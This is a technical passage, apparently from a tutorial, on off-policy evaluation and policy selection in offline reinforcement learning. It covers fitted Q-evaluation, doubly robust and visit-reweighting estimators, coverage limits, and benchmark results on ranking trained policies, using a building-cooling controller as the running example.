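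Better estimation cannot fix hidden confounding. Suppose the operator lowers the water temperature whenever she sees a crowd arrive, and the log contains no head count. Low settings then precede high energy use, and any estimator will attribute the crowd's effect to the setting. Uehara and colleagues explain that in such cases the data do not determine the policy's value without further assumptions.

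### Fitted Q-evaluation

Regression methods avoid products of ratios by learning the new policy's Q-function. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) does this by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly:

1. Start with $Q_0 = 0$ for every state and action.
2. For each row of the log, compute the target $r + \gamma Q_{k-1}(s',\pi)$, where $Q(s',\pi)$ is the average of $Q(s',a')$ over the actions the new policy would take in $s'$.
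3. Fit the next Q-function to these targets by least squares, within a chosen class of functions $\mathcal F$ such as a neural network:

$$Q_k = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\big(f(s,a) - r - \gamma\, Q_{k-1}(s',\pi)\big)^2$$

4. After $K$ rounds, average $Q_K(s_0,\pi)$ over the starting states $s_0$.

$N$ is the number of rows. The loss resembles the squared TD error that favoured the wrong values in the earlier example with states A and B, but the Q-function inside the target stays fixed during each fit. The target's variance is therefore the same for every candidate $f$. In the A and B example, the first round gives A and B their correct values of +1 and −1, and the second gives the start state its correct value of 0.

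After $K$ rounds, the estimate covers the reward of the first $K$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 100 rounds leave out 37% of the total discount weight, and 500 rounds less than 1%.

A simple identity shows how errors in the Q-function affect the final estimate. For any $\hat Q$, with $V(\pi)$ as the policy's true value,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[\hat Q(s_0,\pi)\big] - V(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[\hat Q(s,a) - r - \gamma\,\hat Q(s',\pi)\big]$$

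The error in the value estimate is the average Bellman residual over the situations that the *new* policy would visit, divided by $1-\gamma$. This follows from adding up the discounted TD errors over an episode of the new policy. On average, each step's $\hat Q$ cancels the $-\gamma\hat Q$ from the step before, which leaves the first Q-value minus the return. Positive and negative residuals can also cancel in this average.

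The regression keeps the residual small on the log's own rows, and the coverage coefficient $C$ limits how much larger it can be where the new policy goes. Jiang and Xie derive an error of the order of

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{N}}$$

for a close relative of FQE, where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of functions in the class. The analysis of FQE itself is similar, except that the log has to cover the new policy's visits at each step separately. In the one-state example, $C$ is 1.8, while the corresponding factor for importance sampling was $1.8^{20}$, or about 127,000.

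Good features can relax the coverage requirement further. If the Q-function is linear in the water temperature, records at 42°F and 46°F determine the value at 44°F, even though the operator never used that setting and $C$ is therefore infinite. Otherwise, the estimate at 44°F may be wrong, and the log contains no data that would reveal the error.

### How FQE can diverge with perfect data

The bound holds only if the function class is *Bellman complete*, meaning that for any Q-function in the class, the expected targets computed from it also form a function in the class. It is not enough for the class to contain the true Q-function. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that FQE can diverge even when the class contains the true Q-function, has only one parameter, and is fitted exactly to infinite data.

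Two states are enough to show how. Episodes start in state 1, which leads to state 2, which leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, and there is only one action. The class assigns the value $\theta$ to state 1 and $2\theta$ to state 2, so $\theta = 0$ is exactly right. Both states have a target of $2\gamma\theta$, but no function in the class gives them equal values unless $\theta$ is zero. If half the rows come from each state, the least-squares compromise is

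$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{1\times 2\gamma\theta + 2\times 2\gamma\theta}{1^2 + 2^2} = 1.2\,\gamma\,\theta$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, any small error in $\theta$ grows by 19% a round and is about 5,500 times as large after 50 rounds. Poor coverage does not cause this growth, since $C$ is only about 2. Giving each state its own parameter would fix the problem, but a larger function class does not always help, because it also contains more functions whose targets may fall outside the class.

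Weighting each row by how often the new policy would visit it also fixes this example. The policy spends 99% of its discounted time in state 2, and with those weights an error shrinks by a little under 1% a round. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) takes this approach, which requires first estimating how often the new policy would make those visits.

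FQE can also fail when the recorded state omits something relevant, as it did on the sepsis simulator of Nie and colleagues. Although FQE never takes a maximum over actions, the policy it evaluates may have learned from the same log to prefer actions whose value was overestimated. If FQE's Q-function also overestimates those actions, the evaluation will contain the same error.

### Estimates from a learned model

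An analyst can also learn how the building responds and then run the new policy in the learned model. She fits the distribution of the next state, $\hat T(s'|s,a)$, and the reward, $\hat r(s,a)$, by supervised learning, simulates $M$ episodes from realistic starting states, and averages their returns:

$$\hat V_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\hat r\big(s_t^{(m)},a_t^{(m)}\big), \qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot|s_t),\quad s_{t+1}\sim\hat T(\cdot|s_t,a_t)$$

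When there are few states and each state-action pair has its own table entry, the model-based calculation gives the same result as FQE run to convergence. The two methods differ once they have to generalise. Uehara and colleagues think models have an advantage in tuning, because cross-validation can at least compare their one-step predictions, whereas FQE has no natural cross-validation score. They add that the next state is harder to model than the value if the state has many dimensions.

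A model can predict single steps well and still give a poor estimate of a policy's performance. If its temperature predictions are 0.05°F too high at every step, the simulation could be off by 14°F after a day if nothing corrects the drift. A model that often ignores the action, like the network Luo and colleagues trained, would give very different controllers nearly the same estimate.

### Why a doubly robust estimate needs only one correct component

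Regression and importance sampling have complementary weaknesses. The doubly robust estimator starts from the Q-function's prediction and uses importance sampling only to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat Q(s_0,\pi) + \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\rho_{0:t}\big(r_t + \gamma\,\hat Q(s_{t+1},\pi) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

If $\hat Q$ is correct, the bracket after $\rho_{0:t}$ averages zero for every state and action, so its weighted average is also zero, even if the weights are badly wrong. This leaves only the first term, which is correct. If the weights are correct, weighting $\hat Q(s_t,a_t)$ by the current ratio makes its average equal $\hat Q(s_t,\pi)$, which cancels the term carried over from the previous step. All the $\hat Q$ terms therefore cancel on average, however wrong $\hat Q$ is, leaving the per-decision estimate.

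The one-step example, with a true value of 0.9, shows this in numbers. Take a wrong Q-function that rates the two actions at 0.6 and 0.2. On its own it predicts $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.56$. With the correct weights, the average correction is

$$\tfrac12 \times 1.8 \times (1-0.6) + \tfrac12 \times 0.2 \times (0-0.2) = 0.34$$

which brings the estimate to 0.90. Now suppose the analyst also misjudges the old policy and uses weights of 1.2 and 0.4. The estimate becomes 0.76. With those wrong weights and the correct Q-function, it would be exactly 0.9, because there would be nothing to correct.

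When both parts are wrong, the bias in this one-step case is the average product of their errors:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}\big[(\hat w - w)(r - \hat Q)\big]$$

Two small errors therefore produce a much smaller one. Uehara and colleagues state that if the analyst fits the two parts on one half of the data and computes the estimate on the other, both errors need only shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$ for the estimate to reach the best possible accuracy. Flexible methods such as random forests and neural networks can often achieve that rate.

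The doubly robust estimator can still be badly wrong if both of its components are badly wrong. It also still uses products of ratios, although they now multiply only what $\hat Q$ failed to predict. If that remainder is a tenth as large as the return, the variance falls roughly a hundredfold, so the 100,000 episodes in the example would be equivalent to about 500 instead of five. This gain soon disappears as episodes get longer.

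Some variants of doubly robust estimation limit the effect of large importance weights. Weighted doubly robust estimation normalises the weights, as weighted importance sampling does. MAGIC applies the weighted correction to the early part of an episode, where the weights are still moderate, and uses $\hat Q$ for the rest. It combines estimates that switch at different points, choosing the mixture that minimises the estimated error.

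### Reweighting visits instead of episodes

A policy's value depends only on how often it visits each state and action, and not on the order of events that led there. That makes it possible to replace the product of ratios with a single one:

$$V(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\mathcal D}}\big[\omega(s,a)\,r\big], \qquad \omega(s,a) = \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)}$$

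In the one-state example, $\omega$ is either 1.8 or 0.2, regardless of episode length. The log's two million steps therefore have an effective sample size of about 1.2 million steps, compared with five episodes when whole episodes were weighted.

The difficulty is that nobody knows $\omega$, even if the old policy's probabilities are on record, because it depends on where the new policy would lead. But visits have to balance. The new policy's visits to any state consist of episodes that start there and arrivals from elsewhere. As an equation that must hold for every function $f$,

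$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\omega(s,a) f(s,a)\big] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[f(s_0,\pi)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\omega(s,a) f(s',\pi)\big]$$

In the two-state example, half the rows come from each state, so the equation is $\tfrac12\omega_1 = 0.01$ for state 1 and $\tfrac12\omega_2 = 0.99\,(\tfrac12\omega_1 + \tfrac12\omega_2)$ for state 2. The solution is $\omega_1 = 0.02$ and $\omega_2 = 1.98$. With many states, most methods search for the $\omega$ that minimises the equation's largest violation over some class of test functions $f$. The behaviour policy's probabilities do not appear in the equation, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate them.

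This search optimizes two function classes against each other, which is hard to do reliably with neural networks. Voloshin and colleagues found an early version highly competitive on long episodes in small tabular problems but difficult to set up for image inputs. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) instead learns the ratio by repeated fitting, as FQE does for the Q-function. According to van der Laan and colleagues, the underlying update brings any candidate ratio closer to the true one when distance is measured over the log's distribution, whereas Bellman updates do not always bring a candidate Q-function closer to the true one.

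An estimated ratio can also correct an estimated Q-function:

$$\hat V_{\text{DRL}} = \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[\hat Q(s_0,\pi)\big] + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\hat\omega(s,a)\big(r + \gamma\,\hat Q(s',\pi) - \hat Q(s,a)\big)$$

By the identity in the FQE section, the error of $\hat Q$'s prediction is its average Bellman residual over the new policy's visits. The second term estimates that error from the log and removes it. Kallus and Uehara, who introduced this estimator, call it double reinforcement learning. It is doubly robust, meaning that either $\hat Q$ or $\hat\omega$ may be wrong as long as the other is right, and it contains no products over time. It can also converge to the right answer from one long run, which suits a building that never restarts, provided the building's dynamics stay the same.

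All of this relies on the Markov assumption. According to Uehara and colleagues, if the state is Markov and the two policies visit similar states, the lowest variance that standard estimators can achieve with large samples grows at most with the square of the horizon. If the future depends on the whole history, that variance grows exponentially. An analyst can restore the Markov property by including the whole history in the state, but the visit ratio then becomes the same product of action ratios as before. If the last hour of readings is enough to restore the property, adding only those readings avoids that product.

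### What no estimator can do

Suppose two buildings differ only in how they respond to 44°F, a setting the operator never used. Their logs would be identical and so lead to the same estimate, as with the replaced chiller. If a controller that always chooses 44°F would use 1,000 kWh a day in one building and 1,200 in the other, that estimate must be off by at least 100 kWh in one of them. Assumptions about the functions involved do not remove the need for coverage. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline reinforcement learning theory, reports that without any coverage assumption, the data required can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of features, the horizon and the number of actions, even under Bellman completeness.

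Some coverage may not be enough either. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved that the number of samples needed to estimate a policy's value can grow exponentially with the horizon, whatever the algorithm, even if every policy's Q-function is exactly linear in known features and the log covers every direction of those features well. Supervised learning would be easy under similar conditions. The log can cover the features well without covering the states that the new policy would reach, so each step back from the end of an episode can enlarge the error in the estimate, as each round did in the two-state example.

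This is a worst case, and it doesn't mean that every long problem is hopeless. The reviews by Jiang and Xie and by Uehara and colleagues (the latter appeared in Statistical Science (2026) in August) describe several sets of conditions under which the required data grow only polynomially with the horizon:

- The state is Markov, the log covers the state-action pairs the new policy would visit, and the function class is Bellman complete. FQE then works.
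- Bellman completeness fails, but one chosen class contains the true Q-function and another contains the true visit ratio. The value estimate can then converge even if the estimates of these two functions do not.
- The Q-function is linear in known features, and a certain matrix, $A$ below, is safely invertible.

Least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTDQ) relies on the last of these. It writes the Q-function as $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$, where $\phi$ is the vector of features, and solves one set of equations instead of iterating:

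$$A\theta = b, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\phi(s,a)\big(\phi(s,a) - \gamma\,\phi(s',\pi)\big)^\top\big], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\phi(s,a)\,r\big]$$

In the two-state example, $A = \tfrac12(5 - 6\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is −0.47, and LSTDQ finds the right answer where FQE diverged. But at $\gamma = 5/6$, $A$ is zero and the equation has no unique solution. Near that point, a little noise in the rewards produces a large error.

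Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, identify the quantity that controls this error. With $\phi_0$ for the average features at the start under the new policy and $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[\phi\phi^\top]$, it is

$$C_\phi = (1-\gamma)^2\,\phi_0^\top A^{-1}\Sigma A^{-\top}\phi_0$$

For large logs, the error is on the order of $\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{C_\phi\log(1/\delta)/N}$. In the two-state example, $C_\phi$ is about 0.001 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 720 at $\gamma = 0.83$, although the ordinary coefficient $C$ is below 2 in both cases. Coverage in this setting therefore depends on both which states the log contains and how the features change from step to step. If the features are also Bellman complete, keeping $C_\phi$ small requires only that the log cover the direction of the new policy's average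 feature vector.

The format of the log can matter too. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows that a linear Q-function and a finite $C$ are enough if the log contains whole episodes. An owner should therefore store records in sequence rather than as shuffled rows.

A practitioner can rarely confirm any of these conditions from the log alone. Steier notes that Bellman completeness can rarely be checked in practice, and $C$ is unknown for an untested policy. The practitioner therefore also has to rely on knowledge of the system, such as an engineer's judgement that the sensors capture what matters and that the operator has used settings like the new ones in similar weather.

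| Method | What it requires | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | Known action probabilities; some chance of every action the new policy might take; no hidden confounding | A few episodes carry nearly all the weight, and the variance grows exponentially with the horizon |
| Per-decision importance sampling | The same | Late rewards remain as noisy as before |
| Weighted importance sampling | The same, with enough effective episodes | The estimate leans towards the old policy's value |
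| Fitted Q-evaluation | A Markov state; coverage of the new policy's visits; a Bellman-complete function class | Divergence, or a stable but biased estimate that rests on extrapolation |
| Learned model | A Markov state; accurate predictions wherever the new policy goes | Small prediction errors accumulate, or the model ignores the action |
| Doubly robust | Coverage as for importance sampling; correct action probabilities or a correct Q-function | Both parts are wrong, or long episodes bring back the exponential variance |
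| Visit reweighting | A Markov state; coverage of the new policy's visits; function classes that can represent the visit ratio and test it | The search for the ratio is unstable or settles on a wrong one |
| Double reinforcement learning | A Markov state; coverage of the new policy's visits; a correct visit ratio or a correct Q-function | Both parts are wrong, often because the state omits something relevant |

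## How well do these estimates pick the best of several policies?

Suppose the engineer has trained twenty controllers from the operator's log and estimated the value of each with FQE, but can install only one or two. Ranking the controllers correctly then matters more than estimating each one's value accurately.

### Why ranking can be easier than estimation, and selection harder

Write each estimate as the true value plus an error $b$ that all candidates share and an error $e_i$ of its own. The difference between two estimates is then

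$$\hat V_i - \hat V_j = (V_i - V_j) + (e_i - e_j)$$

In the earlier example, all three estimates were 20 units too low, but comparing them still identified the right controller because the shared error cancelled.

The individual errors do not cancel, and picking the highest estimate tends to pick a large positive error, as it did among the twenty untested actions. Suppose the true values of the twenty controllers have a standard deviation of 5, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, all normally distributed. On average, the highest estimate is then 21 above the group's mean, but the controller it belongs to is only about 4 better than the mean, while the best of the twenty is about 9 better. Picking the highest estimate is still better than picking at random, but that estimate exaggerates the chosen controller's advantage fivefold.

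The problem gets worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose all twenty controllers are equally good. Ten stay close to the operator's settings, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The other ten depart from those settings, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 20. One of the second ten will then have the highest estimate more than 99% of the time. In offline reinforcement learning, the estimates for policies that depart from the operator's settings also tend to be too high.

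### Two ways to score a ranking

Researchers who know the true values usually score a ranking in two ways. Spearman's *rank correlation* compares the whole order. With $d_i$ for the difference between a policy's true and estimated rank among $n$ policies, and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It is 1 for a perfect order, −1 for a reversed one, and about 0 on average for a random one. *Regret at k* looks only at the top of the list. It is the value lost if someone tries the $k$ policies with the highest estimates and keeps the best of them:

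$$\text{regret@}k = \max_{i} V_i - \max_{i\,\in\,\text{top } k} V_i$$

Take five controllers and let value mean the percentage of energy saved relative to the operator:

| Controller | True saving | Estimated saving | True rank | Estimated rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 15 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 18 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 14 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | −5 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 16 |

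The rank correlation is $1 - 6 \times 22/120 = -0.1$. An owner who installs only the top-ranked controller gets E, which wastes energy, so regret at 1 is $12 - (-5) = 17$. Trying the top two adds B, which cuts the regret to 2, and trying the top three adds A, which cuts it to 0.

Most of the error in ranking and selection comes from overestimating controller E. Without E, the rank correlation would be 0.8 and regret at 1 would be 2, even though the other four estimates are all 3 to 8 points too high.

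### A test in which FQE ranked policies well

In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) trained 256 policies for each of ten simulated tasks, which ranged from swinging up a pole on a cart to steering a humanoid body from camera images. Behaviour cloning produced 64 of the policies. Another 128 came from critic-regularised regression (CRR), which also copies recorded actions but can give more weight to those with high Q-values. The last 64 came from D4PG, which moves the policy towards high Q-values with nothing to keep it near the data. All three trained their Q-functions with the same update rule, so the comparison isolates the effect of how each trains its policy. The team then ran every policy for 100 episodes to measure its true value.

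The first ranking of the policies used the Q-functions from training, averaged over the starting states. Nearly all of these estimates were too high, with the largest overestimates for D4PG and the smallest for behavior cloning. In the humanoid tasks, D4PG appeared to produce the best policy but actually produced the worst.

Next, they fitted a new Q-function to each finished policy with FQE, using the same log. This greatly reduced the overestimation for every algorithm, although FQE still greatly overestimated the value of D4PG's humanoid policies. Among cloned policies alone, and among CRR policies alone, the rank correlation was above 0.9 on most tasks. Regret at 5 was often close to zero for these two algorithms, and usually far below the regret of picking the median policy. For D4PG on the humanoid tasks, the rank correlation stayed low, which also spoiled the ranking of all 256 policies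 together.

Paine and colleagues conclude that offline selection is feasible if the candidates come from algorithms that stay near the data and are re-evaluated with FQE. Their evidence supports this for the conditions they tested, which were favourable. The logs covered other agents' entire training runs, including successes and failures. The candidates also differed a lot, with learning rates a hundredfold apart and eight checkpoints per run. They did not test how the type of logged data affects selection.

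### Less favourable tests

In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) tested a wider range of estimators on two groups of tasks. In the first group, the logs again came from agents' training runs, and the candidates had learned offline from those same logs. In the second, the logs came from sources such as random actions, human demonstrations and experts, and most candidates were snapshots of agents that had trained online. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first group and 0.25 in the second.

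The table gives medians over the nine tasks in the first, easier group. Regret is normalised so that 0 means no loss and values near 1 mean losing almost everything the best policy offered.

| Estimator | Median rank correlation | Median regret at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model, autoregressive | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| FQE, distributional | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Learned model, feed-forward | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| FQE, squared loss | 0.70 | 0.30 |
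| Weighted doubly robust | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Visit reweighting, power method | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Visit reweighting, DICE | −0.11 | 0.44 |
| Weighted importance sampling | −0.17 | 0.54 |

(The autoregressive model predicts the components of the next state one after another, and the distributional version of FQE learns a distribution of returns instead of an average.)

Some methods failed badly on individual tasks, which the medians don't show. On the humanoid running task, FQE with a squared loss had a rank correlation of −0.02 and a regret of 0.99, so all five policies it ranked highest were nearly worthless. Importance sampling, last in the table, had a correlation of 0.91 on the same task. The autoregressive model failed on the ball insertion task, with a correlation of −0.33 and a regret of 0.85. Fu and colleagues found that this model gave all policies similar values when it did badly, while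 distributional FQE severely overestimated poor policies.

A good rank correlation does not guarantee low regret either. On a task with a swimming fish, the power method and distributional FQE had similar rank correlations (0.56 and 0.59), but their regrets at 5 were 0.02 and 0.49.

In the second group of tasks, FQE had the lowest error and the lowest regret at 1, but importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator had higher rank correlations than FQE. Results varied a lot between logs of the same task. Many of these tasks had only 11 candidates, and a random ranking of 11 policies has a correlation of 0.25 or higher, or -0.25 or lower, nearly half the time. The average correlation of 0.25 over many tasks is probably better than chance, but a correlation of 0.25 on a single task could easily arise by chance.

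The earlier comparison by Voloshin and colleagues tested 33 estimators in eight environments and found that none was clearly best. MAGIC combined with FQE most often had an error within 10% of the lowest, at 30%, followed by FQE alone at about 24%. The study measured errors in estimated value, not in the ranking of policies, so it cannot show which estimator is best for choosing a policy. Its logs also covered the actions of the new policies, which a building's log may not do.

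### When the log comes from a working system

*NeoRL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark designed to resemble industrial practice more closely. Its 52 tasks include simulated industrial control, energy storage in buildings, stock trading and sales promotions. The policies that produced most of the logs performed at about 25%, 50% or 75% of an expert's level. They usually took their preferred action, so the logs contain little variety.

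The team trained seven algorithms with various settings and three random seeds. They then chose one policy per algorithm in three ways: by its true return in the simulator, by FQE, and by weighted importance sampling. The two estimators used a separate test log. The table shows some of the resulting average ranks among ten competitors, where 1 is best.

| Competitor | Chosen by true return | Chosen by FQE | Chosen by weighted importance sampling |
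|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | 2.19 | 4.35 | 4.60 |
| CRR | 4.00 | 4.56 | 4.42 |
| Policy already in use | 4.88 | 3.33 | 3.69 |
| Behaviour cloning | 5.04 | 3.33 | 3.77 |

With perfect selection, CQL clearly beat both the policy in use and a clone of it, but it fell behind both when selection used FQE. Training had produced better policies, but neither estimator reliably identified them. The policy in use rose in the ranking between the columns only because the policies chosen for other algorithms got worse. Cloning probably suffers less from poor selection because its candidates all resemble the policy in use.

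Qin and colleagues conclude that current methods "could hardly select the best policy". When many candidates were extremely poor, the estimators gave high values to some of them and low values to others. In other cases, they gave similar values to policies whose true returns differed widely. The team suggests developing estimators that rank the candidates directly, since selection does not require their exact values.

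### Why the results differ

Both the breadth of the log and its match with the candidate policies matter. Logs of whole training runs record the outcomes of many good and bad decisions, and policies trained on them tend to visit similar states. A narrow industrial log gives an estimator much less information. In the second group of Fu and colleagues' tasks, some logs were broad, but the candidates had not been trained on them and could behave quite differently from the logged behavior. These benchmarks changed several conditions at once, so they can't show how much of the gap each condition caused.

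Voloshin and colleagues separately varied several conditions that make estimation harder, most of which occur together in a building. Longer horizons made all the estimators less accurate, especially those that use importance weights. So did a larger difference between the old and new policies, though regression methods such as FQE were affected less when data were scarce. When the recorded state left out relevant information, hybrid methods did substantially better than regression alone.

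The spread of the candidates also affects the score. If their true values have standard deviation $s$ and the estimates have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the ordinary correlation between estimate and truth is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}$$

This correlation is 0.89 when $s$ is twice $\sigma$, but 0.45 when $s$ is half of it. The same estimator therefore has a much higher correlation on a mixture of half-trained and finished policies than on a shortlist of good ones. A wrong choice from the shortlist loses less return, so the engineer should look at regret as well as correlation.

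Gao and colleagues released NeoRL2, a successor to NeoRL, in 2025. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes its tasks as drawing on industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare, with delayed effects, outside disturbances and small logs. That paper uses NeoRL2 to compare training algorithms, and its own method did best on four of the seven datasets. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison on three simulated robots from the original NeoRL. Such scores measure how well trained policies perform in a simulator, but not whether an engineer could have picked the best policy from the log.

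An owner with a narrow log should therefore expect results closer to those of Qin and colleagues than to those of Paine and colleagues, unless a test on similar data shows otherwise. Considering only policies that stay close to the logged data should make the ranking more reliable, but it may exclude the controller that would save the most energy.

### Off-policy classification

Some tasks, such as a robot's attempt to grasp an object, end in either success or failure. For these, *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) proposed a score that measures how well a Q-function separates the actions in successful episodes from the rest. The score does not estimate a policy's value.

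They call an action *feasible* if the best possible policy could still succeed after it, and *catastrophic* if no policy could. Suppose an episode lasts $T$ steps, and success earns 1 and failure 0. Let $\epsilon$ be the policy's average chance per step of taking a catastrophic action while success is still possible, and $c$ the largest chance that bad luck ruins a feasible one. Then

$$V(\pi) \ge 1 - T(\epsilon + c)$$

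With 20 steps, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and no failures caused by chance, the policy succeeds at least 80% of the time. Like Ross and Bagnell's bound for imitation learning, the argument adds up the chances of a first mistake.

The log doesn't directly show which actions were catastrophic. Every action in a successful episode must have been feasible, but a failed episode may contain many good actions and one bad one. The method therefore treats the actions in failed episodes as unlabelled. With a threshold $b$ that separates high from low Q-values, the score is

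$$\text{OPC}(Q) = \Pr\big(Q(s,a) > b \mid \text{successful episode}\big) - \Pr\big(Q(s,a) > b\big)$$

Suppose 40 of 100 recorded actions come from successful episodes. One Q-function rates 36 of those 40 above its threshold, and 12 of the other 60. Its score is the fraction of actions from successful episodes above the threshold minus the fraction of all actions above it, which is $0.90 - 0.48 = 0.42$. Another Q-function rates 30 of the 40 and 45 of the 60 above its threshold, so its score is $0.75 - 0.75 = 0$. Each Q-function uses the threshold that maximises its score, so overestimating every action by the same amount doesn't change the score. SoftOPC, a variant without a threshold, subtracts the average Q-value of all recorded actions from the average for actions in successful episodes.

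The team used 4,000 earlier grasping attempts to score 15 models for a real robot arm. The models' true success rates ranged from 17% to 91%. The rank correlation with true success was 0.94 for SoftOPC and 0.87 for the version with a threshold. TD error had a positive correlation of 0.48, so models with larger errors tended to do better. Another measure, which sums how much better or worse the recorded actions are than the policy's own choices, had a correlation of about 0.8 in simulated grasping but only 0.50 on the real robot.

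These are strong results for a real system, but the 15 models covered a very wide range of quality. In a small artificial task, SoftOPC's correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.18 when random actions replaced 60% of the policy's choices. The scores are also computed only on recorded actions, so a Q-function can score well and still overrate an unrecorded action that its policy would take. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the log's distribution is a strong assumption.

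Paine and colleagues compared SoftOPC with the average Q-value at the starting states, using FQE's Q-functions for both. The starting-state value ranked the policies better on nearly all tasks, even though they had chosen the definition of success that worked best for SoftOPC. To use SoftOPC on a cooling plant, the engineer would first have to define a successful day. Defining it by a limit on energy use would mostly separate mild days from hot ones.

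### Counting the harm of bad candidates

Regret at $k$ does not measure what happens while someone tries the $k$ policies. In the five-controller example, regret at 3 is zero, but finding controller A requires also running controller E, which wastes energy. If the policies treated patients, trying a bad one could injure someone.

Kiyohara and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, argue that estimation error, rank correlation and regret can all miss this risk. They borrow a measure from finance and treat the top $k$ policies as a portfolio:

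$$\text{SharpeRatio@}k = \frac{\max_{i\,\in\,\text{top } k} V_i - V(\pi_\beta)}{\text{standard deviation of } V_i \text{ over the top } k}$$

The numerator is the gain of the best policy tried over the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the tried policies' true values. In the example, the operator's saving is 0 and the three policies ranked highest are E, B and A, with true savings of −5, 10 and 12. The standard deviation of these savings is 7.6, so the ratio is $12/7.6 \approx 1.6$. An estimator that ranked A, B and C highest would also have zero regret at 3, but its ratio would be 5.8.

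The ratio can be high for mediocre policies if their results hardly differ. Three controllers that save 2.9%, 3.0% and 3.1% would score 38. The ratio is also undefined for a single trial, where the standard deviation is zero. When one bad trial could do serious harm, reporting the lowest true value among the top $k$ next to the regret is more informative. That value is −5 for the estimator that put E first, and 7 for the one that chose A, B and C.

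## How can the evaluation method itself be chosen and tuned?

The size, learning rate and number of rounds of the network that FQE uses to learn its Q-function can decide the outcome, as they did on Nie and colleagues' sepsis simulator. The engineer can't check which settings are right, because the log does not contain the true value of any new policy. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a chicken-and-egg situation, because tuning the training algorithm requires an evaluator that also needs tuning.

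Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that most research papers avoid the problem by running their policies in a simulator and reporting the best settings. The original CQL experiments chose a learning rate this way. A building owner who has only a log has no simulator in which to do this.

### Why selection can need as much data as evaluation

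Liu and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, selecting the best policy needs as much data as evaluating a policy, even though selection only has to identify the best policy, not estimate its value. Their proof shows how to turn any reliable selection method into an evaluation method.

A method for selecting between policies can also be used to estimate one policy's value. Suppose that value lies between 0 and 100. The analyst adds a new start state with two actions. One gives a reward $r$ and ends the episode, and the other gives no reward and leads to the system's usual start. The method then selects between a policy that takes the reward, whose value is exactly $r$, and one that enters the system and follows the policy of interest. If it selects the second at $r = 50$, the policy of interest has a value of at least about 50, and the analyst next tries $r = 75$. Otherwise, she tries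 $r = 25$. Each selection halves the range, so seven narrow it to less than 1. All seven can use the same log because the analyst defines the added step.

A selection method that needed far less data than evaluation would therefore also give a data-efficient evaluation method, which earlier proofs rule out in the worst case. With $A$ actions and $H$ steps, picking a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best can take on the order of $A^{H-1}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, no matter which policy collected them. For two actions and 20 steps, $A^{H-1}$ is about 524,000.

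Individual problems can be much easier. If all the candidates are equally good, any choice is right, even if their common value is hard to estimate. Where a reliable evaluator exists, selection is not much harder than evaluation. The analyst has to estimate each candidate's value to within $\varepsilon/2$, and the data required grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. At a given accuracy and a 5% risk of failure, going from one candidate to 20 roughly doubles the data required.

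### When the Bellman residual is a cheaper guide

Training often produces a Q-function whose policy simply takes the action with the highest Q-value. The Q-function of the best possible policy satisfies its own Bellman equation, with a maximum over the next action:

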